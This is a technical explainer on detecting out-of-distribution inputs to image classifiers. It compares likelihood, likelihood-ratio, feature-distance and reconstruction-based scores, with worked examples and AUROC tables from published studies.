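The credal wrapper uses the same ten trained networks as the deep ensemble. It takes the lowest and highest probability that any member gives each class, instead of the average, and measures how much the entropy could vary within those limits. This change alone raises the near-OOD AUROC from 0.783 to 0.800, almost three times the gain from replacing one network with an ordinary ensemble. The subensemble does worse than one network in all three columns. Its members share everything except the last layer, so their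 predictions can differ only slightly. Monte Carlo dropout barely differs from the single network on OOD images, despite its 100 passes.

Both evidential methods score lower than the single network in every comparison. The posterior network, which derives its evidence from estimated densities, performs close to chance on OOD images. The gap is smaller on CIFAR-10, where the evidential network scores 0.861 on near-OOD and 0.890 on far-OOD images, compared with 0.872 and 0.912 for the single network. Methods that look acceptable with ten classes may therefore fail with a thousand.

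The benchmark may understate what ensembles can do, because all ten ImageNet members began from the same pretrained weights and differed only through the randomness of fine-tuning. On CIFAR-10, where the team trained members from scratch, the ensemble raised the near-OOD AUROC from 0.872 to 0.901, a much larger gain than on ImageNet, although the datasets differ in other ways. The benchmark also leaves out the maximum logit, the energy score and checkpoint scores, so it can't show whether an ensemble beats the alternatives to the MSP that take the least compute.

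Hofman and colleagues recommend deep ensembles to users who need one method for several tasks. For users limited to a single network, they suggest deep deterministic uncertainty, which measures how common an input's internal features are in the training data. On ImageNet, this method scored 0.798 on far-OOD images but only 0.681 on near-OOD ones, where the unmodified network scored 0.777. The suggestion is therefore risky when unfamiliar inputs resemble familiar ones.

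## Density-based signals, or how common such an input is

Scores computed from a classifier's outputs can be high on inputs unlike anything in the training set. A more direct approach is to estimate how common an input is among the training data and distrust predictions on rare ones. Christopher Bishop proposed this in *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* (1994) and demonstrated it on a system that monitored oil flow in pipelines. The developer fits a probability density p(x) to the training inputs, which requires no labels, and rejects a new input x when p(x) is below a threshold. Morningstar, Ham and colleagues recount in *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2020) that a model fitted to four classes detected inputs from a fifth. Each input consisted of only 16 numbers, compared with 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 photograph (three colour values for each of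 32 × 32 pixels).

### Three ways to compute a likelihood

Deep generative models made it practical to fit probability densities to images. A density is probability per unit of volume, so it can exceed 1. Researchers call the density at an input that input's likelihood.

A normalizing flow learns an invertible function f that turns an image x into a list z of equally many numbers. Training makes the z values of the training images resemble draws from a standard Gaussian, whose density p_z has a simple formula. The change-of-variables formula then gives the density of the image:

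log p(x) = log p_z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|.

The last term, the volume term, corrects for how much f stretches or squeezes space around x. For example, in one dimension, if f(x) = x/2, then f maps x = 4 to 2, where the Gaussian density is 0.054. Because f halves all lengths, the density at x = 4 is half that, 0.027.

An autoregressive model predicts the values of an input one at a time, each from those before it, and adds up the logarithms:

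log p(x) = log p(x_1) + log p(x_2 | x_1) + … + log p(x_D | x_1, …, x_{D−1}).

If such a model reads three letters of DNA and gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8, the likelihood of the sequence is 0.1.

A variational autoencoder (VAE) has an encoder, which maps an input to a distribution q(z|x) over short codes, and a decoder, which maps a code back to an input. Its exact likelihood is too expensive to compute, so developers use a lower bound:

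log p(x) ≥ average of log p(x|z) − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)).

The first term measures how well the decoder accounts for the input given its code. The KL divergence in the second term measures how far the distribution of the input's codes is from a fixed distribution p(z).

Papers often report likelihoods in bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of values in the input, so fewer bits per dimension mean a higher likelihood.

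### House numbers that look more likely than the training data

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested Bishop's idea on images. They trained Glow, a normalizing flow, on one dataset and computed the likelihood it assigned to images from another. Their datasets included SVHN (photographs of house numbers), MNIST (handwritten digits) and FashionMNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing).

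| Training data | Test images | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 3.464 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 2.389 |
| FashionMNIST | FashionMNIST | 2.958 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 1.833 |

Both flows gave the unfamiliar images the higher likelihood. The gap between CIFAR-10 and SVHN comes to about 3,300 bits per image over 3,072 dimensions. The whole distribution of SVHN likelihoods was shifted upwards, so the gap was not caused by a few outliers. An autoregressive model and a VAE behaved the same way, and averaging the likelihoods of five flows changed almost nothing. A flow trained on SVHN, however, did not give CIFAR-10 images the higher likelihood.

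A detector that rejects low-density inputs therefore does much worse than chance on these pairs. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, measured AUROCs of 0.095 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN and 0.089 for FashionMNIST against MNIST. Rejecting high-density inputs instead would fix these two cases but fail on others, such as random noise, which has such a low likelihood that rejecting low-density inputs detects it perfectly.

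### Why unfamiliar images get high likelihoods

Nalisnick and colleagues noticed that CIFAR-10 and SVHN have similar average pixel values but that SVHN's vary less, so that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. They approximated the gap in log-likelihood for a simplified flow whose volume term is the same for every image, and the approximation predicted a higher likelihood for SVHN whatever the flow's parameters. It also predicted that greying an image, which moves its pixel values towards the middle, would raise its likelihood, and their experiment confirmed this. They called the approximation crude, but a one-dimensional example shows the effect exactly. In *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, Zhang and Wischik (2022) take a Gaussian with variance 1 as the training distribution and a narrower one with the same centre as the unfamiliar source. If the narrower one has a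 standard deviation of 0.1, the average log-likelihood is −1.42 for familiar points and −0.92 for unfamiliar ones, even though the density model is perfect.

Input complexity gives a more general explanation. In *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models*, Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) estimated each image's complexity by the size of its compressed file. Models trained on CIFAR-10 tended to assign higher likelihoods to simpler images, with a correlation between compressed size and likelihood stronger than −0.9. When the researchers simplified images of random noise by averaging larger and larger blocks of pixels, the likelihood rose at each step. Compressed size alone would detect unfamiliar images about as well as the likelihood does.

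Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021) derive the link to complexity in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*. For inputs from any source Q, the average log-likelihood under a model P is

−KL(Q ‖ P) − H(Q),

where H is entropy. The first term falls as Q moves away from what the model learned, which is what a detector needs. The second rewards any source with little variety. Suppose the training data contain pattern A half the time and four other patterns an eighth of the time each, and the model has learned these probabilities exactly. The average log-likelihood of the training data is −2 bits. A source that always produces A differs from the model by 1 bit and has zero entropy, so its average is −1 bit, which is higher.

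Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem acknowledge that this argument has a limit. In the example, A also occurs in the training data. If the source of CIFAR-10 could never produce a house number, a perfect model would give house numbers zero density. Real models give them high density, so imperfect fit is probably part of the cause.

Several findings suggest where the fit goes wrong. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem cite work showing that flows learn generic features of images, and that low-level features dominate the likelihoods of convolutional models. Zhang and Wischik describe work in which models restricted to small patches gave unfamiliar images about the same likelihoods as full models did. Flows and VAEs may also fit poorly because they map their data to a Gaussian, which has a single peak, while many datasets fall into clusters. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2019), in *Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution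 Inputs in Deep Generative Models*, trained Glow on only the trousers and sneakers of FashionMNIST. Replacing the single peak with one per class raised the negative log-likelihood of MNIST digits from 1,372 to 2,680, making them much less likely. But a single-peaked model trained on either class alone still gave the digits a high likelihood, so a mismatch in the number of peaks can't be the whole explanation.

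If poor fit is the cause, separately fitted models should err in different ways. Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato (2019) use this idea in *Bayesian Variational Autoencoders for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They rescale the likelihoods that M models give an input so that they sum to one, then compute a score, 1 / Σ w_m², from the resulting weights w_m. With five models, the score is 5 if all give the same likelihood and close to 1 if one gives a far higher likelihood than the rest. A low score marks the input as unfamiliar. They report better detection than earlier methods on common benchmarks, although averaging the likelihoods had not helped.

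### High density where almost no data lie

The flow trained on CIFAR-10 gives house numbers a high likelihood but never generates one. This is possible because the probability of a region depends on its volume as well as its density. A standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions is densest at its centre, but the volume near the centre is so small that nearly all samples lie about √3,072, or 55, away from it. If such a Gaussian were centred on a plain grey image, that image would have the highest density, but samples would almost never resemble it.

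Kamkari and colleagues made a geometric version of this argument in 2024 using local dimension, which is roughly the number of independent ways an input can vary while remaining plausible under the model. Simple images tend to have a low local dimension, and a model can concentrate a high density in a very thin region around them. Suppose a model puts 1% of its probability on a strip that covers a ten-thousandth of a unit square and spreads the rest evenly. The density is about 100 on the strip and 1 elsewhere, but only one sample in a hundred comes from the strip. Their detector therefore combines the likelihood with an estimate of local dimension, and counts a high likelihood as evidence that an input is common only where the local dimension is also high.

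A simpler repair is to reject inputs whose likelihood is unusual in either direction. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) turned this into a statistical test in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*. Information theorists call the inputs whose −log p(x) is close to its average the typical set. The test takes a batch of inputs and rejects all of them if

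|average of −log p(x) over the batch − average over the training set| > ε.

To choose ε, the developer draws many batches of the same size from held-out familiar data and picks a value at which almost all of them pass.

With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test caught 42% of SVHN batches of two images and all batches of ten, while rejecting about 1% of familiar batches. With Glow trained on ImageNet, it caught only 20% of CIFAR-10 batches of ten and 74% of batches of 25. In some cases it failed completely. With Glow trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, CIFAR-10 images had nearly the same likelihoods as the faces, so no test based on likelihood alone could tell them apart. The test also relies on batches, which is a limitation when someone submits a single photograph and needs an answer for it.

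The likelihood leaves out much of the information in a flow's output. If all 3,072 numbers in z equal 1, its distance from the centre is a typical 55.4, but identical values are clearly not random draws. In *The Signal in the Noise*, Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026) find that unfamiliar inputs produce atypical z values in ways the likelihood misses. They test how well the z of a single input fits the Gaussian noise it should resemble. Their method needs no unfamiliar examples and controls how often it rejects familiar inputs. They found no bias towards simple images.

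### Comparing two densities

Ren and colleagues traced the problem to what they call background statistics. In FashionMNIST and MNIST images, the likelihood was closely related to the share of black pixels (a correlation of 0.85), and digits on a mostly black background have many of those. Their remedy is to train a second model that learns the background but not the content, and to compare the two:

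score(x) = log p(x) − log p_background(x).

The background model has the same design as the first, but it is trained on inputs with some of their values, typically 10–20%, replaced at random. This destroys shapes but leaves overall statistics roughly intact. If both models give the black pixels the same likelihood, those pixels cancel out of the score. With an autoregressive model, this likelihood ratio raised the AUROC from 0.089 to 0.994 for FashionMNIST against MNIST, and from 0.095 to 0.930 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN.

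A harder and more realistic test used bacterial DNA. Biologists keep discovering new kinds of bacteria, so a classifier trained on the known ones will encounter new ones in use. The familiar data were 250-letter fragments from ten classes known before 2011, and the unfamiliar test data came from 60 classes discovered after 2016. The background statistic was the share of the letters G and C, which strongly affected the likelihood but is a poor indicator of whether a bacterium is new.

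| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.525 |
| Likelihood | 0.626 |
| MSP | 0.634 |
| Ensemble of 20 classifiers | 0.695 |
| Likelihood ratio, altered inputs only | 0.732 |
| Likelihood ratio, altered inputs and a penalty on large weights | 0.755 |

At the threshold that accepted 80% of familiar fragments, the best ratio cut the share of unfamiliar fragments accepted from 66% to 47%. A laboratory would still accept nearly half of the fragments from unknown bacteria. Ren and colleagues chose the method's settings using 60 further classes discovered between 2011 and 2016. They say simulated unfamiliar data can be used instead when no such examples exist.

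The complexity correction of Serrà and colleagues is a ratio too, with a general-purpose file compressor as the second model. If L(x) is the compressed size in bits per dimension, then

score(x) = log₂ p(x) / D + L(x),

where D is the number of values in the image. Suppose a familiar photograph takes 3.5 bits per dimension under the model and 5.0 with the compressor, for a score of 1.5. A house number takes 2.4 and 3.0, for a score of 0.6. The house number has the higher likelihood but the lower score, because the trained model saves fewer bits on it. The table gives AUROCs for models trained on CIFAR-10.

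| Unfamiliar images | Glow, likelihood | Glow, corrected | PixelCNN++, likelihood | PixelCNN++, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.083 | 0.950 | 0.083 | 0.929 |
| CelebA | 0.621 | 0.863 | 0.624 | 0.776 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.582 | 0.736 | 0.526 | 0.535 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.663 | 0.716 | 0.642 | 0.589 |
| CIFAR-10 test images | 0.564 | 0.618 | 0.506 | 0.514 |

The correction works best on images much simpler than the training data. It adds little for CIFAR-100 with PixelCNN++, an autoregressive model, and makes TinyImageNet harder to detect. The last row uses CIFAR-10's own test images as a check. They should score 0.5, because the familiar group in this experiment was the training images. Glow's corrected score gives 0.618, so part of its 0.736 on CIFAR-100 probably comes from distinguishing training images from any new images.

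Zhang and Wischik argue that these ratios are the correct method and that density alone was never the right quantity. An input can be rare in the training data but even rarer elsewhere, so deciding where it came from requires comparing the two sources. The Neyman–Pearson lemma shows that, among all tests that wrongly reject a given share of familiar inputs, the one based on the ratio p_in(x) / p_out(x) misses the fewest unfamiliar ones. The same ratio also gives the highest possible AUROC. Bishop's rule is the special case in which p_out is constant, which assumes that all possible unfamiliar inputs are equally likely, and images of house numbers do not fit that assumption.

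In an example from Li, Lu and colleagues, leaving out the second distribution makes detection worse. Familiar values come from a Gaussian centred on 0 and unfamiliar ones from a Gaussian centred on 2, both with variance 1. The exact density of the familiar data ranks values by how close they are to 0, which gives an AUROC of 0.86. The ratio ranks smaller values as more familiar, which gives 0.92. But if the unfamiliar values were centred on −2 instead, the same ratio would give 0.08, while the density would still give 0.86. A ratio is best only for the alternative it assumes, and operators seldom know what unfamiliar inputs they will receive. Zhang and Wischik leave open how to choose a second distribution that works against many kinds of unfamiliar data.

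Density also depends on the scale used to record the input. Suppose x has density 2x between 0 and 1, so the density is three times as high at 0.9 as at 0.3. If the developer records x³ instead, the change-of-variables formula gives a density of 2/(3x), which is three times as high at x = 0.3 as at x = 0.9. The ranking reverses even though the recorded values carry the same information. A ratio of two densities at the same input keeps its ranking because the change-of-variables factor cancels.

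### The repairs on the same models

Morningstar and colleagues compared several fixes using the same set of Glow models trained on CIFAR-10. They applied the typicality test to single images. Their own method, DoSE, records several statistics for each training image and measures how common a new image's values are. For Glow, the statistics are the likelihood and its two parts, the Gaussian density of z and the volume term.

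| Unfamiliar images | Likelihood | Typicality | Ren's ratio | DoSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.064 | 0.870 | 0.064 | 0.973 |
| CelebA | 0.914 | 0.848 | 0.914 | 0.976 |
| ImageNet, reduced to 32 × 32 pixels | 0.794 | 0.754 | 0.795 | 0.914 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.520 | 0.548 | 0.520 | 0.569 |

Typicality fixes the SVHN failure but does slightly worse than low likelihood alone on CelebA and ImageNet. DoSE does better because two images can have the same likelihood for different reasons, one with an unusual z and another with an unusual volume term. It also detected CIFAR-10 images with a model trained on CelebA, a task on which typicality reached an AUROC of only about 0.6.

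The ratio made no difference for SVHN, although Ren and colleagues had used it to raise the AUROC to 0.930 on the same pair of datasets. Morningstar and colleagues suspect that the ratio needs an autoregressive model, whose likelihood is a sum over pixels that splits naturally into background and content. They also kept the share of altered pixels fixed, whereas Ren and colleagues had tuned it. Results for the plain likelihood also vary between studies. For CelebA, Morningstar and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.914, and Serrà and colleagues report 0.621. Both groups used Glow trained on CIFAR-10, so the difference may come from how they prepared the images or which familiar images they chose.

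None of these methods separates CIFAR-100 from CIFAR-10 well. The two datasets contain similar small photographs but show different objects, and that difference has little effect on a likelihood computed from pixels.

The failure may be specific to images and similar data. The title of a 2026 paper, *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, implies that it is rare in tabular data, so Bishop's rule may still suit data that come as rows of measurements. For images, one option is to keep the flow and change its input. In *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, Kim (2026) adds more noise to an image the less it resembles a stored bank of familiar images. The noise lowers the likelihood of unfamiliar images, so that familiar images score higher, as expected. The method works even when the flow receives only noise instead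 of the image, which suggests that much of the detection comes from the comparison with the stored images.

### Distance in a classifier's feature space

The other option is to compute likelihoods on a pretrained network's internal features instead of on pixels. Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025) did this with a diffusion model in *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*. The likelihood performed on par with the best detectors, and they conclude that the earlier failures came from properties of image space and not from likelihood itself.

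Most feature-based methods use a much simpler density. A method from 2018 by Kimin Lee and colleagues takes a classifier's features h(x), usually from the layer just before the logits, and assumes that the features of each class k follow a Gaussian with its own mean μ_k. All classes share one covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the features vary and how they vary together. The squared Mahalanobis distance to class k is

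d_k² = (h(x) − μ_k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_k),

and the confidence score is minus the smallest of these distances. Because the classes share Σ, ranking inputs by this score is the same as ranking them by the density of the best-fitting class.

Suppose there are two features with variances of 4 and 0.25, no correlation between them, and a class mean at (0, 0). The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are equally far from the mean in ordinary distance. Their squared Mahalanobis distances are

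2²/4 = 1 and 2²/0.25 = 16.

The first point is one standard deviation from the mean and the second is four, so only the second looks unfamiliar. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (2025) points out that directions with little variance get the most weight. That makes the score sensitive to estimation error. If the developer had estimated the smaller variance as 0.5, the second point's squared distance would have been 8 instead of 16.

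A density model that fits the features better does not necessarily detect unfamiliar inputs better. Li, Lu and colleagues started with the Gaussian model used in the Mahalanobis method and gradually replaced its covariance with one that treats all directions alike. As they did so, the model's fit to familiar data kept getting worse, but its detection of unfamiliar inputs kept improving. *OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025) similarly reports that partly trained flows on images matched fully trained ones at detection and mostly beat them.

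The relative Mahalanobis distance applies the idea of the likelihood ratio in feature space. It subtracts the distance under a single Gaussian fitted to all the classes together from the ordinary Mahalanobis distance. For example, three equally common classes could be centred at (−12, 0), (0, 0) and (12, 0), each with the variances above. Over all the classes, the first feature then has a variance of 100 and the second still has 0.25. The point (2, 0) has a relative distance of 1 − 0.04 = 0.96, and (0, 2) has 16 − 16 = 0. The order of the two points has reversed because the second feature does not help to tell the classes apart, so its contribution cancels out. This helps if that feature reflects something irrelevant, such as brightness, but hurts if unfamiliar inputs differ from familiar ones mainly in that feature.

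Another variant, Mahalanobis++, first scales every feature vector to length 1, so (3, 4) becomes (0.6, 0.8). *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) notes that this removes the effect of the vector's length and requires no tuning. According to *MahaVar* (2026), the scaled features also fit the Gaussian assumption better. *MahaVar*'s own method also uses the distances to the other classes. A familiar input tends to be close to one class and far from the rest, so squared distances of 4, 20 and 22 are stronger evidence of a familiar input than 4, 6 and 7, although the smallest distance is the same.

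Results vary widely with the data. In the experiments of Ren and colleagues, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.942 for FashionMNIST against MNIST but 0.525, close to chance, on bacterial DNA. They suggest this is because clothing and digits are quite distinct, whereas new bacteria are scattered among the known ones on the family tree. *COMBOOD* (2026) calls the performance of its own regularized version of the distance on near-OOD images "far from satisfactory". By contrast, *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) found that the distance detected three kinds of disturbance in brain recordings, including shuffled recording channels, better than scores based on a classifier's predictions did.

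The choice of layer also matters. Developers can compute distances at several layers and learn how much weight to give each, but this requires examples of unfamiliar inputs. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) warns that such weights often depend on the examples used and may not work for other kinds of unfamiliar input. No choice of weights can distinguish a familiar input from an unfamiliar one if the network maps both to the same features at every layer used.

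### Nearest neighbours and the trust score

The Gaussian assumption fails when a class has several clusters. Suppose half the horse photographs in a training set show horses from the side, with a feature value near −3, and half from the front, with a value near 3. The class mean is 0, so an input with that value has a Mahalanobis distance of zero even though no training photographs are there. Nearest-neighbour methods avoid this by measuring the distance from an input's features to the closest training examples, often to the k-th closest so that one stray example has little influence. For the input at 0, that distance is about 3, far more than for a typical horse photograph. These methods require the developer to store the training features, or a sample of them, and search them for every new input. *Pseudo-label Induced Subspace Representation Learning for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection*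 (2025) describes both nearest-neighbour and Mahalanobis methods and notes that some researchers also train the network to pull the examples of each class together, which makes either distance more informative.

These distances measure whether an input is familiar and ignore whether the predicted label is right. The trust score, which Heinrich Jiang and colleagues introduced in 2018, uses distances to judge the label:

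trust score = distance to the nearest class other than the predicted one / distance to the predicted class.

The method first discards training examples in sparse regions, because a few mislabelled or unusual ones could distort the distances. Suppose the classifier labels a photograph "cat". If the nearest remaining cat is at a distance of 2 and the nearest dog or horse is at 6, the score is 3. If the two distances were swapped, the score would be 0.33 and the label would probably be wrong. Jiang and colleagues reported that the score identified correct and incorrect predictions better than the classifiers' own confidence did.

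The trust score is a ratio, so it does not measure how far an input is from the training examples overall. An airplane at a distance of 20 from the nearest cat and 60 from the nearest dog scores 3, the same as the well-placed cat, even though its nearest neighbour is ten times as far away.

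## Reconstruction-based signals, or how well a model can rebuild the input

Likelihoods and feature distances estimate how common an input is. A less direct test is to train a model to rebuild familiar inputs, then see how well it rebuilds a new one. This doesn't require labels or computing a probability density.

### Compress, rebuild, compare

The usual model for this purpose is an autoencoder, a network in two parts. The encoder E turns an input x into a short list of numbers, called the code, and the decoder D turns the code back into something of the original size. For example, an MNIST digit has 784 pixels, and its code might have 16 numbers. The reconstruction error is the squared difference between the input and the rebuilt version:

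error(x) = ‖x − D(E(x))‖².

If three pixels with values 0.2, 0.9 and 0.4 are rebuilt as 0.3, 0.7 and 0.4, the squared error is 0.01 + 0.04 + 0 = 0.05. Training makes the average error on familiar inputs small. The code is too short to describe every possible picture, so the network must rely on regularities in its training data, such as the shapes of pen strokes. It should rebuild inputs without those regularities badly, so a developer can use the negative of the error as a confidence score.

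Training lowers the reconstruction error on familiar inputs but does not constrain it on others, so a model may also rebuild unfamiliar inputs well. The CMS Collaboration (2025) calls this failure outlier reconstruction in *Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection*. The collaboration runs a particle detector at CERN and looks for signs of new physics that nobody has described in advance.

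A model can accurately rebuild an input that is far from its training data. Suppose the training points are two-dimensional and centered on the origin, with a standard deviation of 1 horizontally and 0.1 vertically. If the model can store only one number per point, the best choice is the horizontal coordinate, and the decoder sets the vertical one to zero. The point (1, 1) is then rebuilt as (1, 0), a squared error of 1, which is a hundred times the training average of 0.01. The point (100, 0) is far from all the training data, but it is rebuilt exactly, with an error of zero.

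### The width of the bottleneck

Denouden, Salay and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance*, found the same behaviour in real autoencoders. They trained one on images of the digit 0, with 16 numbers in the code, and found other digits that it rebuilt better than about half of the zeros in the test set. Their remedy adds the Mahalanobis distance between the input's code and the average training code:

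novelty(x) = α × distance(E(x)) + β × error(x).

The weights α and β are each one over the standard deviation, on held-out familiar data, of the quantity they multiply, so neither quantity dominates. In the two-dimensional example, a typical familiar point has a novelty of about 2. The point (1, 1) has a novelty of about 72, nearly all from its error, and (100, 0) has a novelty of about 166, all from its distance.

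The code, or bottleneck, also has to be the right size. If it is too narrow, the network rebuilds even familiar inputs badly. If it is as wide as the input, the network can learn to copy anything. The table shows AUROCs from Denouden and colleagues for an autoencoder trained only on the digit 2 and then used to tell 2s from the other digits.

| Numbers in the code | Error alone | Error plus distance |
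|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.872 | 0.820 |
| 4 | 0.900 | 0.918 |
| 16 | 0.827 | 0.938 |
| 64 | 0.696 | 0.937 |
| 256 | 0.699 | 0.787 |
| 798 | 0.652 | 0.599 |

With the reconstruction error alone, the best width is 4, and performance drops soon above that. With the distance added, any width from 4 to 64 works about equally well. The right width still depends on the data. For the digit 1, the error alone scored at least 0.998 at every width, probably because all other digits are more complicated than a single stroke. At the best width for the error alone, adding the distance raised the AUROC for eight of the ten digits but lowered it from 0.920 to 0.802 for the digit 5. Without unfamiliar examples to test on, a developer can't directly check whether adding the distance will help or hurt.

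The CMS Collaboration changes the training instead. It builds on the normalized autoencoder, which treats the error as an energy and gives each input the density

p(x) = exp(−error(x)) / Ω,

where Ω makes the total probability one. Training lowers the error on familiar inputs and raises it on inputs sampled from this density. A point such as (100, 0) has a low error, so the sampling tends to find points like it, and training then raises their error. The collaboration's own version minimizes the Wasserstein distance between the sampled inputs and the training data, which is the cost of reshaping one distribution into the other. On simulated particle jets, it detected a wide range of hypothetical signals that an ordinary autoencoder missed. The price is a more expensive training procedure, because the developer has to draw new samples at every step. The result is also a density model in all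 but name.

### Noise as an adjustable bottleneck

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, and Graham, Nachev and colleagues (2022), in *Denoising diffusion models for out-of-distribution detection*, used one to avoid choosing a bottleneck in advance. At noise level t, the noisy version of an image x is

x_t = √a_t × x + √(1 − a_t) × ε,

where ε is random Gaussian noise and a_t falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as t rises. With little noise, most of the image survives and the model has little to rebuild. At the highest level nothing survives, and the model invents a new image that resembles its training data. The noise limits how much information gets through, and a tester can change its amount without retraining the model.

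Their method, known as DDPM-OOD, works as follows:

1. Add noise to the input at 100 different levels.
2. Let the diffusion model denoise each noisy version.
3. Compare each result with the original in two ways, by squared pixel differences and by LPIPS, which compares the features that a pretrained image network computes for the two images.
4. Express each of the 200 differences in standard deviations from its average on held-out familiar images, and average the results.

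If familiar images have an average error of 0.020 at some noise level, with a standard deviation of 0.005, an error of 0.035 scores 3 because it is three standard deviations above the average. Denoising from 100 starting levels would normally take 50,500 evaluations of the network per image. A faster sampling method reduced this to 5,050.

Graham and colleagues compared the method with autoencoders and with a diffusion model that starts from a single noise level. The table gives AUROCs.

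| Familiar images | Unfamiliar images | Autoencoder | Autoencoder plus distance | One noise level | DDPM-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.032 | 0.045 | 0.378 | 0.979 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.027 | 0.096 | 0.673 | 1.000 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.994 | 0.993 | 0.904 | 0.990 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.753 | 0.718 | 0.602 | 0.685 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 upside down | 0.501 | 0.509 | 0.542 | 0.632 |

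Autoencoders trained on images of objects or faces rebuilt house numbers better than the kind of images they were trained on, so they ranked almost every pair in the wrong order. Likelihoods fail on house numbers in the same direction. The latent distance, which had helped with digits, hardly helped here. DDPM-OOD completely reversed the order. Its use of many noise levels may not be the only reason, because the single-level version also lacked the LPIPS comparison. DDPM-OOD was still weak on faces and on upside-down photographs, which contain the same pixels as the familiar upright ones.

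A 2023 method by Zhenzhen Liu and colleagues, called LMD, hides part of the image instead of adding noise to all of it. A diffusion model fills in the hidden part, and the detector compares the result with the original. If a model trained only on animals is given an airplane with its middle covered, it should fill in something that does not match. Like the other reconstruction-based methods, LMD assumes that the model will rebuild unfamiliar images badly.

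### When unfamiliar inputs are easier to denoise

Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026), in *DUO*, worked out when that assumption fails. Their analysis concerns an ideal denoiser, which outputs the average of all clean inputs that could have produced the noisy one. Let D_in be the ideal denoiser for the familiar source and D_out the ideal denoiser for the unfamiliar one. The detector has only D_in. At a fixed noise level, they proved that

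average error of D_in on unfamiliar inputs − its average error on familiar inputs = B + M.

B is the error of D_out on its own source minus the error of D_in on its own source, so it is negative when the unfamiliar inputs are easier to denoise. M is the average squared difference between the two denoisers' outputs on noisy unfamiliar inputs, so it is never negative. The proof splits the error of D_in on an unfamiliar input into the error of D_out and the gap between the two denoisers. The cross term averages to zero because D_out outputs the average.

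A one-dimensional example shows how the sum can be negative. Suppose familiar values come from a Gaussian with variance 4, unfamiliar values come from a Gaussian with variance 0.25, both are centred on zero, and the added noise has variance 1. The ideal denoiser multiplies the noisy value by 0.8 for the familiar source and by 0.2 for the unfamiliar one. Their errors on their own sources are also 0.8 and 0.2, so B = 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. Noisy unfamiliar values have variance 1.25, so the mismatch is M = (0.8 − 0.2)² × 1.25 = 0.45. The sum B + M is −0.15, so the detector's denoiser has a smaller error on unfamiliar values (0.65) than on familiar ones (0.80).

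Javid and colleagues measured both terms for house numbers, with CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 as the familiar data and trained networks in place of the ideal denoisers. B was negative at every noise level they examined, and M offset only 18% to 51% of it. Scoring by squared pixel error alone gave AUROCs of 0.148 and 0.122. DDPM-OOD's much better results on house numbers show that the choice of comparison and noise levels matters a great deal, but the underlying problem remains. When the familiar data were ImageNet pictures reduced to 64 × 64 pixels, DDPM-OOD scored only 0.208 against house numbers.

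The decomposition also corrects the claim in *EigenScore* (Shoushtari, Wang and colleagues, 2025) that an ideal denoiser is guaranteed to make larger average errors on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones. The proof compares two denoisers on the same inputs, whereas a detector applies one denoiser to inputs from two sources. In the Gaussian example, D_in has a larger error than D_out on the unfamiliar values (0.65 against 0.2), as the proof requires, but its error on the familiar values is larger still.

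### Two sheets and the plane between them

Javid and colleagues describe a case where the familiar data lie on two parallel sheets and the unfamiliar data lie on the plane halfway between them. Both kinds of data vary in the same way along the sheets, so only the direction across the sheets matters. Suppose the sheets are at −1 and 1 in that direction, and the unfamiliar plane is at 0. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the ideal denoiser turns a noisy value y into tanh(y/σ²), which lies between −1 and 1.

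With σ = 0.3, noise might move an unfamiliar input from 0 to 0.3. The denoiser then returns 0.997, close to the nearer sheet, so the squared error is about 1. If noise moves a familiar input from 1 to 0.7 or 1.3, the denoiser returns almost exactly 1. The unfamiliar input therefore has the larger error, as a detector needs.

With σ = 3, a noisy value gives little indication of which sheet it came from, so the denoiser outputs a value near the middle. If noise moves an unfamiliar input from 0 to 3, the denoiser returns 0.32, a squared error of 0.10. If noise moves a familiar input from 1 to 4, the denoiser returns 0.42, a squared error of 0.34. If noise moves that familiar input to −2 instead, the denoiser returns −0.22, a squared error of 1.49. The unfamiliar input now has the smaller error because it lies in the middle, close to the denoiser's outputs.

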